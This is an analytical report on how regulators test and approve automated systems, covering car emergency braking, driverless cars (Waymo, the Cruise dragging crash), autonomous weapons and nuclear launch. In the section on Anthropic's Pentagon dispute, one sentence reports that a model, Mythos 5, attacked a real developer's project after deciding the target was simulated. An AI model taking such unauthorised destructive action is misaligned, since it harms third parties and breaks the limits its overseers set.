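Two tests check for false braking at 50 miles per hour. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks; in the other, it drives between two parked vehicles. The software fails if it adds 0.25 g or more of deceleration, about a quarter of what a hard stop produces. Consumer Reports wanted a limit of zero, but NHTSA answered that decelerations below 0.25 g are hard to measure and unlikely to cause a crash.

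The tests are run on dry roads with no fog, low sun, overhead signs or bridges, and the braking system is required to work only in those conditions. They use one specified adult mannequin and one child mannequin, so a system could pass every test and still fail to detect someone wearing reflective strips. The test with an adult crossing from the left is run only in daylight, although the woman Uber's test car killed in Tempe was crossing from the left at night.

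Carmakers objected that a no-contact rule would force the software to brake earlier and cause more false stops. Honda gave the example of a left-hand bend where a car parked on the right seems to be straight ahead until the road turns. The carmakers' trade association proposed allowing contact with pedestrians at up to about 16 miles per hour in the faster tests. NHTSA replied that better sensing could follow the shape of the road, and that hitting a person is unacceptable at any speed. The carmakers are right that avoiding a collision requires an earlier decision than softening it. How many extra false stops this causes depends on the quality of the system, and the two track tests are too few to measure the number.

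Carmakers also asked that a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five of seven runs, but NHTSA insisted that it succeed in every run. One successful run is weak evidence of reliability, because a brake that works 90% of the time has a 90% chance of passing it. The same brake would have only a 12% chance of passing 20 separate runs, so a carmaker that expects thorough testing needs a much more reliable system.

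NHTSA considered replacing its false-braking tests with transparency requirements. One would have made carmakers keep documents showing that they had followed ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Another would have made cars record data whenever the software cut the speed by more than 12 miles per hour. Fiat Chrysler argued that the agency needs to know only that a product meets the standard, not how the company developed it. Volkswagen said that judging whether a stop was justified usually takes camera images, which most of its cars could not store. NHTSA kept the track tests, which it admits are only a baseline, and dropped both alternatives, noting that it can demand a company's existing records during an investigation. Those records can help after a pattern of false stops has appeared, but they may not include the camera images.

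The rule also requires a warning light when the system detects a malfunction or a blocked sensor, and it forbids an off switch in most cars. NHTSA estimated the cost at $354 million a year, most of it for software.

Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. In 2024 the agency believed carmakers were already close. One of six 2023 models had avoided the vehicle ahead at least once in every type of test, and at least one had met all the pedestrian requirements. But in IIHS night tests, only 12 of 114 systems avoided the pedestrian dummy every time. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, preliminary tests of 2025 models show that brakes still do not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for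 data on false braking. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and finds it odd when the government is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking.

A court challenge to the rule was on hold in spring 2026 while the government prepared this proposal, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2026). IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that the 20 carmakers that made a weaker, voluntary commitment in 2016 have met it and now fit automatic braking to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. The commitment only requires tests at speeds up to 25 miles per hour, and a car traveling at 50 needs four times the distance to stop.

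### Crashes prevented and crashes caused

The largest study of these brakes comes from a partnership in which carmakers share data with NHTSA. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. It compares each kind of crash the brake might prevent with a control group of crashes it should not affect:

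effectiveness = 1 − (R₁ / C₁) / (R₀ / C₀)

R is the number of relevant crashes and C is the number of control crashes, for cars with the brake (1) and without it (0). If equipped cars have 50 relevant crashes for every 100 control crashes, and other cars have 100 for every 100, the brake prevents half of the relevant crashes. The method doesn't require knowing how far each car has driven.

In the PARTS study, automatic emergency braking cut crashes into the vehicle ahead by 49%, and those in which someone had at least a moderate injury by 55%. Newer versions cut all such crashes by 53%, compared with 44% for older ones. Crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles fell by only 8.5%, far below the 27% that IIHS found for pedestrian crashes. The two studies covered different vehicles and crashes, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the benefit to people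 on foot is less certain. PARTS had no record of whether drivers had left the system switched on, so it may prevent somewhat more crashes when it is on.

Investigations of phantom braking give a rough idea of the harm caused when vehicles brake unnecessarily. NHTSA opened one into Honda Accords and CR-Vs in 2022 after 278 complaints, six of which alleged a collision, as Automotive Fleet reported. By April 2024, the investigation covered about three million vehicles, with 47 crashes and 93 incidents involving injuries, according to CBT News.

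A recall in May 2026 shows that a hazard can arise without a broken part. NHTSA (2026) lists 421,078 Hyundai vehicles whose camera software may apply the brakes too early and without warning. Hyundai said it had tuned the software conservatively to detect imminent crashes. Consumer Reports (2026) counts 376 reports, about one for every 1,100 vehicles, and four crashes in which another vehicle hit a Hyundai from behind. A software update is meant to fix the problem.

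These injuries are few compared with the 24,321 that NHTSA expects its rule to prevent each year. The American fleet is roughly a hundred times as large as the group of Hondas under investigation. If the whole fleet had the same record, and all 93 injury incidents had happened in one year, there would be about 9,000 such incidents. People don't report every false stop, so the true figure could be higher, but it would have to be several times the reported one to cancel the benefit.

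### Approving a machine that does all the driving

Regulators can judge an automatic emergency brake by how much it improves on a driver working alone. When software does all the driving, they have to decide whether it is safe enough to replace the driver, and no list of track tests covers everything a driver does.

The draft United Nations regulation on automated driving systems requires several kinds of evidence of safety. The manufacturer must have a safety management system, which authorities audit, and must present a safety case. Authorities check the claims in the safety case with track and road tests, and the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report incidents after approval. The system should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the world forum for vehicle regulations, which planned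 to vote in June. The draft has one version for countries that approve vehicles before sale and another for countries, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own.

Britain has put a similar standard into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than matching the average driver. In an invented example, if drunk, distracted and speeding drivers cover 10% of the miles and cause half of the injuries, the remaining drivers cause injuries at 56% of the average rate (0.5/0.9). A machine that is 20% safer than average would still fall well short of that standard. Regulators would have to work out the careful driver's rate, but crash statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest.

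The Act makes a company, the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how the vehicle drives. It also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the system's driving. The government plans to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. A separate permit scheme allows earlier pilots of driverless passenger services.

No federal agency in the United States approves the driving ability of automated vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet equipment standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk. States decide who may operate on their roads. In California, the motor vehicle department issues the required permits, and a second regulator licenses paid rides. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

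Some equipment standards assume a human driver. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes a change that would remove one such assumption. The change is still a proposal, despite the headline. It would apply the braking standard differently to vehicles with and without manual controls (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA extended the comment period by 30 days and also plans to ask the public how it should test a system's driving. No federal standard currently specifies when a driverless car should brake, only how quickly it must be able to stop.

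### The record of driverless cars

Waymo has by far the longest driverless record in the United States. In a 2025 study, its researchers compared the crashes in 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January of that year, with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same cities. They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drove most and allowed for minor injury crashes that people never report to the police. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is wide, from 39% to 99%, because serious crashes are rare.

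Critics point out that Waymo's employees did the analysis and that the company chooses where and when its cars drive. The figures for human drivers also include drunk drivers and old cars without automatic emergency braking. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, done with Waymo, addresses some of these objections. It used liability claims instead of police reports and found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Compared only with newer human-driven cars, the reduction was still 90%. Swiss Re could not remove drunk drivers from the comparison, so neither study shows how Waymo compares with the careful and competent driver of British law.

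There is now good evidence that Waymo's cars injure people less often than average drivers do on the city streets where they operate. The company has passed 200 million miles, but by the calculation behind the 275-million-mile figure, that is not yet enough to establish whether its cars also kill fewer people. Counting deaths also requires deciding whether to include crashes that the Waymo didn't cause. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. A count of all crashes involving Waymo cars includes that death.

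These results also do not carry over to motorways, snow or another company's software. Outsiders often have less information about other companies. Tesla, for example, asked NHTSA to withhold the descriptions of its early robotaxi crashes as confidential, so readers could count the crashes but not tell what the cars had done.

Waymo's recalls reveal faults that its low injury rate does not:

- In December 2023 two of its cars hit the same pickup truck minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and the software mispredicted its movement both times, as one would expect of a systematic failure.
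- In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars whose earlier software could hit chains, gates and similar barriers.
- In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 because they could drive past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 violations, some of them after a software update that was supposed to solve the problem.

Passing a school bus rarely injures anyone, so the fault could have persisted for years without affecting the injury statistics. The district found it because its buses have cameras.

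### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. It then drove on for about 20 feet with her trapped underneath, and she was seriously injured.

Cruise had designed its cars to pull out of traffic after a minor collision so they would not block the road. The software wrongly classified this collision as an impact on the car's side, which called for pulling over. A camera had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not track them. Stopping was the safe state only if the car stayed stopped, which depended on the software correctly identifying what the car had hit.

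When Cruise met several regulators the next day, more than 100 of its employees already knew that the car had dragged the woman. Staff played a video, or tried to over a poor internet connection, but did not mention the dragging. Cruise later hired a law firm, which found that the staff had meant for regulators to learn of the dragging from the video. California's motor vehicle department said it had seen the video only up to the car's first stop and learned about the rest from another agency. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

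The omission changed what regulators could predict. In the shorter version, a human driver caused the crash and the automated car braked as well as it could, so regulators had no particular reason to expect another failure. The full version revealed a fault in every Cruise car. A table of crashes would not have shown the difference, because either version would count as one injury crash started by another driver.

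On 24 October California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the danger and the company's misrepresentation. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a collision. The full data, unlike the first account, also allowed Cruise to estimate that such a collision might recur with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles.

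Cruise's penalties for the omission were small compared with the business it lost. It paid $112,500 to the California regulator that licenses paid rides and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

NHTSA's reporting order required an account of the crash but relied on Cruise to write it. Britain's Act makes it a specific crime for a company to give false safety information about an automated vehicle or to withhold such information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is badly hurt. This gives staff a strong reason to mention what a video shows, but a regulator who can obtain the car's own recordings does not have to rely on staff to mention it.

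## Weapons control and nuclear launch

Unlike a car's automatic brake, an automated weapon meets inputs that somebody has chosen to make it fail. Soldiers try to trick it by changing how their vehicles look, how they move and what radio signals they give off. Armed forces still delegate some decisions to machines for much the same reason as carmakers, which is that people may react too slowly. A missile, for example, may arrive before its target's crew has had time to think.

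### Predicting failures against an enemy

Suppose a program that recognises military trucks always fails when a truck is under a certain pattern of netting, and such trucks make up one in 1,000 of the test images. If nobody deliberately arranges the scenes in which the program is used, this fault will also make it miss one in 1,000 trucks there. An enemy who discovers the pattern can put the netting over every truck, and the program will then miss all of them. The test measured the average failure rate correctly, but that rate depends on the mix of scenes, which the enemy now controls.

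Realistic tests are scarce. Testers can imitate the jamming and decoys they know about, but an enemy will hide its most effective methods until a war. A driverless-car company can collect data from millions of miles of ordinary driving, whereas a weapon may enter its first battle with almost no data from actual use. Its mistakes may also be impossible to undo. A missile may hit the wrong aircraft, and a country under attack may retaliate before anyone explains that the attack was an accident.

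Battlefield data are often incomplete, false or unlike the data that developers used, so operators can be certain that an autonomous system will sometimes fail but cannot foresee how. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls these failures "known unknowns".

Secrecy makes failures in automated weapons harder for outsiders to predict. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that reflective strips could prevent some cars from detecting a pedestrian, publishing the result helped road crews and carmakers. If an army published a similar finding about a weapon, an enemy could use it to evade that weapon. Armed forces want their weapons to be predictable only to their own side, so outsiders seldom see the test records.

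### Predictable or understandable

In a 2019 working paper for the CCW GGE, the UN's group of experts on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how well people can foresee its performance in a particular circumstance. Holland Michel adds that even a very reliable machine can be unpredictable in operation, and gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Its operators may know exactly how it responds to a wall or a drop, but they can't say in advance what it will do because they don't know what is in the tunnels.

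Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, objects that this is just as true of a soldier sent into the same tunnels. Wood thinks it is more useful to ask whether people can predict what a system will do in each situation it might meet. That is the better test of the machine itself, but a commander also needs to predict which situations it will meet. A weapon that reliably attacks any armoured vehicle is predictable in Wood's sense, but the commander still has to know whether an armoured ambulance is in the area.

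Understandability is how well people can grasp why a system does what it does. It depends on the people as well as the machine, since a display that makes sense to an engineer may mean nothing to a gunner. Predictability can also change with the setting, and a system that is predictable on a test range may not be in a city. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, therefore warn that neither quality is fixed or universally measurable.

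Understanding how a system works and having a record of its performance can each partly make up for a lack of the other. For example, if a ship's gun fires at anything approaching faster than a set speed, a sailor who knows this rule can predict that it will fire at a fast friendly aircraft, even if this has never happened. If a neural network controls the gun instead, the sailor may know only that it fired correctly at 500 test drones. That record is a fair substitute for understanding as long as the next target resembles those drones.

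An opaque weapon is hardest to predict in combat, which is what armies buy weapons for. Its test record is a good guide to its behavior only if combat conditions resemble the tests, and an enemy has every reason to make sure that they don't. The record then loses much of its value, and engineers have no readable rule from which to work out what the weapon's neural network will do.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

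The Patriot, an American air-defence system, tracks objects by radar, uses software to classify them by features such as speed and flight path, and can fire automatically or on its crew's order. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The aircraft also did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The board concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without alerting its crew.

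The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their screen showed a missile heading straight for them and no reply identifying it as friendly. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

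Human approval of this launch added little protection. The crew based their decision on the software's classification and the same missing reply, so they were not an independent check on either.

On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. US Central Command's investigation found that the air-defence crews had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery whose radar had targeted the F-16. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

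In a 2005 summary of its own review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed to poor electronic identification, weak links between air-defence units, and largely automatic operation in which crews learned to trust the software. Automatic operation suited defence against a mass missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot units faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

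| | Number |
|---|---|
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 |
| Enemy missiles engaged | 9 |
| Friendly aircraft shot down | 2 |
| Friendly losses per sortie | 1 in 20,500 |
| Friendly share of the eleven targets | 18% |

Almost everything in the sky was friendly. When real targets are that rare, even an error rate as low as Patriot's, one mistake in 20,500 sorties, makes a large share of the launches wrong. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which made some losses likely.

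People knew about much of this beforehand. The identification equipment had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had made sure it was fixed. John Hawley, a psychologist who had worked on Patriot for the US Army for decades, wrote in 2017 that prewar tests had also revealed errors in classifying aircraft, which the Army had not corrected.

The Patriot's classifier was more transparent than a neural network because people had written its criteria, and an engineer could have compared them with the path of an aircraft coming in to land. Several of the conditions for failure were therefore foreseeable, and some people had already observed them. But this knowledge had not led to a repair or reached the crew in Kuwait in a form they could use within a minute.

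### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. Its revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (US Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

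The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve every shot.

Testing must be realistic and include adversaries who adapt and use plausible countermeasures. Before a weapon enters service, developers must also show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement is sensible because testing will miss some faults, though reprogramming helps only after somebody has noticed one. Once the weapon is in service, the military must monitor it and test any changes.

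The weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. These limits protect people even from failures that nobody foresaw. A drone that can search two square kilometres for ten minutes may still pick the wrong target, but it can reach far fewer wrong targets than one that can search a whole province for a day.

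The directive also calls for technology and data that "relevant personnel" can inspect, audit and explain. It doesn't specify who these people are or how much they must be able to explain. Its requirements for operators are more modest. They must have an interface they can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon with a neural network could meet these operator requirements even if no one could follow the network's computation.

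The directive defines failure broadly. The definition covers jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations as well as coding errors and malfunctions, so a developer cannot excuse a mistake by blaming the enemy. However, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The directive sets no numerical limit like aviation's one in a billion, though it makes a senior official responsible for developing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

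Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before use. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Several categories of weapon are exempt from this review but must still be tested.

| Weapon | Senior review? |
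|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Supervised weapon that defends staffed bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attack, by firing at objects rather than people | No |
| Supervised weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels by firing at objects | No |
| Weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects | No |
| Most other autonomous weapons | Yes, twice |

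A battery that fires automatically at missiles aimed at a base seems to fit the second row. The exemption makes sense because the crew may have only seconds to respond and the intended targets are machines. But the exemption depends on what a weapon is intended to hit, and in 2003 Patriot units hit crewed aircraft while apparently defending against missiles.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. The weapon must still be tested and its legality reviewed, but the senior officials no longer have to verify the results before the weapon goes into use. An urgent need is likely to arise in a war, when conditions change fastest and mistakes are hardest to foresee.

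The policy came under pressure in 2026. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) proposed in July that the department update its definitions, because people could not agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. That month, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reported that a Senate committee had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, although committee approval does not make them law. On 2 October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes guidance issued two months later to advance the plan. A new command would not by itself change the rules for approving weapons, but it could increase the number of weapons that need approval.

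### Explanations in combat

Wood doubts that explainability deserves so much weight in military policy. Many autonomous weapons now in use contain little or no AI. An anti-radiation missile searches for radar signals, and a ship's close-in gun relies mainly on a target's speed and heading. Soldiers need to know when such weapons work and when they don't, but they can learn this through training without becoming engineers.

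Explanations are even less useful during an unsupervised mission, because nobody is there to read them. An explanation written in advance would have to cover every combination of target, angle, light and weather that might affect the weapon, which would make it too long to use. A shorter version might omit the combination that causes a failure.

If a person does supervise the weapon, the explanation has to be short enough to read in combat, so it may leave out the factor causing the mistake. Wood also worries that explanations will make commanders overconfident enough to give a weapon to people who have trained on a similar one but don't know the quirks of the one they are given. Wood would prefer crews to train with a particular system for a long time, as a handler does with a dog, until they can tell when it is about to go wrong. The experiments on apartment prices and beer reviews support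 the concern about overconfidence, though their participants were not soldiers.

Software updates weaken the comparison with a dog. A handler can keep the same dog for years, but an update can change a weapon's behaviour overnight, and the crew's experience may no longer apply. Long training also teaches people only about the failures they happen to see. In Kuwait, a crew could have practised for months without encountering a friendly aircraft that had lost its identification signal and was descending like a missile.

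Wood accepts that explanations help the engineers who design a weapon or investigate its mistakes. The people who approve the weapon also need explanations. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether good test results are enough if a system may be reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons. The pneumonia model with the asthma rule had this problem and would have passed its tests. A weapon that recognised enemy tanks by the desert behind them would also pass any test in that desert.

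Boothby also considers the reply that people make mistakes too. He argues that investigators can usually find out why a person made an error and teach others to avoid it, but may not be able to do so in time, or at all, with an AI system. This is a fair reason to hold machines to a higher standard, but it can be overstated, because investigators can still replay an opaque weapon's inputs and vary them to find out which conditions cause the error.

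Article 36, a British campaign group, goes further than Boothby. It argues that people who don't understand a weapon well enough can't predict what it will do, and so lack meaningful control over it. Wood's simple examples show that the soldier who fires a weapon needs to understand only its limits. But if a weapon uses a large neural network, somebody has to find those limits first, and testing alone may not reveal them.

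### The talks at the United Nations

The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. By the end of 2025, the group had provisionally agreed on much of a possible set of rules. Its *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A weapon can meet this definition even if a person has set its target parameters.

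The text would prohibit using such a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require, though it does not use the words "predictable" or "reliable". Because this requirement concerns the weapon's effects rather than its computation, a commander might meet it with an opaque weapon by using it only at sea, for an hour, against large warships, while using the same weapon in a town could be illegal.

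States would also have to accept that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed. The text lists ways to provide it:

- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- a ban on the system significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including by learning during the mission
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or to make it destroy or disable itself

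Further provisions call for realistic testing, for commanders and operators who understand the weapon's capabilities and limits, and for measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Most of these provisions use "should", while the prohibitions are worded as firm rules. There is no numerical standard for how well anyone must be able to anticipate a weapon's effects, so two governments could test the same weapon, get the same results and disagree about whether it is lawful.

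The treaty's members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. They work by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. According to JURIST, a legal news service, they gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. They will decide only afterwards whether it will be legally binding.

The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and raised procedural objections. Most participating governments disagreed, arguing that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

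The Swiss chair of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that the members had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once. It wants rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

The Russian argument is partly right. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, whatever the technology, and the rolling text repeats this. But existing law doesn't specify how much testing is enough, or how long a weapon may search for targets unsupervised. New rules could make these duties more precise without changing the underlying principles.

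### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense in early 2026 was partly about reliability. The department was already using Anthropic's model Claude widely for tasks such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. It wanted Anthropic to permit any lawful use, but the company would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argues that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the safeguards such weapons would need do not exist. He does not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. He calls the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital and thinks fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defence. He writes that Anthropic offered to work with the department on making the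 systems more reliable, and that the department did not accept.

The statement gives no error rate and no standard that a model would have to meet, but later evidence fits its conclusion. In July 2026, Anthropic's own Mythos 5 attacked a real developer's project after concluding that the target was simulated. A model that can make that mistake should not choose targets for a missile.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. On 27 February, Hegseth said he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic called the designation legally unsound and promised to challenge it in court.

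The department made the designation official in March, and Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures against the company on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law. Both were interim rulings on the government's legal powers, and neither settled whether the models were reliable enough for weapons.

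OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the end of February. Its published terms, which cite Directive 3000.09, rule out using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack and the department can rewrite it.

Neither party to Anthropic's dispute had all the evidence it needed to predict how the model might fail. Anthropic knew more about the model's past failures, while the armed forces knew more about the conditions in which they might use it. A supplier's refusal is therefore a crude safeguard, but it can be useful when the customer cannot inspect the model and the supplier cannot see the missions.

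### Objections that better prediction would not answer

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons would disappear if the systems became reliable enough. Much of the legal case against them would also weaken, because commanders who could foresee an attack's effects could more easily spare civilians.

Some objections to autonomous weapons would remain even if their behavior were predictable. In 2021 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and separately banning those that target people, however predictable they are. The second ban rests largely on ethics, including the view that a machine should not make a decision to kill. Christof Heyns, then a UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that such decisions offend human dignity because a machine cannot appreciate what it means to take a life.

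Critics answer that a shell doesn't appreciate it either, and that a victim gains little dignity from being killed by a frightened or vengeful soldier. Heyns's supporters can reply that a person aimed the shell. How much this matters when the soldier fired at a dot on a screen is a moral question that measuring error rates cannot settle.

A commander's responsibility for a weapon's failure depends partly on whether the failure was predictable. If a commander knows that a weapon mistakes buses for troop carriers and uses it on a busy road, the commander is plainly to blame. Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody could have foreseen the failure in detail. Spazian and colleagues note that it may be impossible to hold people responsible for such harm, even though everyone involved knows that all autonomous systems fail sometimes.

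Better prediction reduces the number of hard cases, but it doesn't determine who is to blame in those that remain. Suppose tests accurately show that a weapon will attack the wrong target once in 10,000 times, and a government accepts that rate. When it does attack the wrong target, the programmers, the commander and the officials who approved the weapon may all have acted reasonably. Somebody has to decide in advance who will answer for the attack and compensate the victims. Under the UN text, people and states remain responsible, but how that responsibility is divided among them is left mostly to national law.

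Greater reliability would even strengthen some objections. A government that needs thousands of soldiers to attack its own citizens may find that some refuse, an obstacle that perfectly predictable machines would remove.

### Nuclear launch

A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions of people and start a war that kills many more. Boothby suggests that a decision to use nuclear weapons may require absolute confidence, or ten on a scale of trustworthiness from zero to ten. No prediction method in use today provides that confidence. Testers would need 30,000 years of realistic operation without a false launch just to show with 95% confidence that an automatic launch system would fire wrongly less than once in 10,000 years.

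The rarity of real attacks also makes any warning doubtful. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is one in a million, and a warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm once in ten years, or about once in 3,650 days. An alarm is then genuine with probability

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 1/3,650), or about 0.4%

These numbers are invented, and the chance of an attack would be much higher in a crisis. But they show why a machine that launched on every alarm would almost certainly start a war by mistake, even with a warning system that seems very good.

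Nuclear warning systems have raised false alarms for reasons their designers had not planned for. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live American warning displays as a large Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced false counts of incoming missiles. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, apparently because it had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he didn't expect a real attack to begin with only five missiles.

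Petrov used knowledge from outside the system, as doctors did when they recognised that the asthma rule was dangerous. He had no proof that the alarm was false and could have been wrong. Putting a person in charge of the decision doesn't guarantee a good one, but a person can question whether a warning makes sense.

Several nuclear powers have made commitments to keep people in control:

| Date | Who | Commitment |
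|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi, for the United States and China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | US Congress, in a statement of policy | AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use takes positive human action |

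Russia did not take part in any of the three. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to transmit launch orders if an attack destroyed the leadership. By most accounts it was only partly automatic, and officers in a protected bunker still had to send the final order.

The commitment by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could make that decision personally but still depend on an AI system that had identified the attack, estimated its size and recommended a response. With only minutes to decide, the president would be in a similar position to the Patriot crew, who had the authority to hold fire but saw little except the machine's mistaken classification. The 2022 commitment is broader because it also covers the actions that inform the decision.

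A 2024 guide from the European Leadership Network, a think tank, recommends supplementing human control with backup systems, alternative systems running in parallel, and procedures for manual intervention when a system malfunctions. Parallel systems would help most if they had different weaknesses. The United States traditionally looks for confirmation of an attack from two types of sensor, such as satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missile. If one AI model interpreted both sets of data, a single fault in the model could make both falsely indicate an attack.

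None of these commitments includes inspections. A state can show visitors a launch procedure that requires two officers to turn keys, but rivals have no agreed way to check what software produced the warning those officers received. Opening a warning system to inspectors might reassure rivals, but it could also show them how to blind the system.
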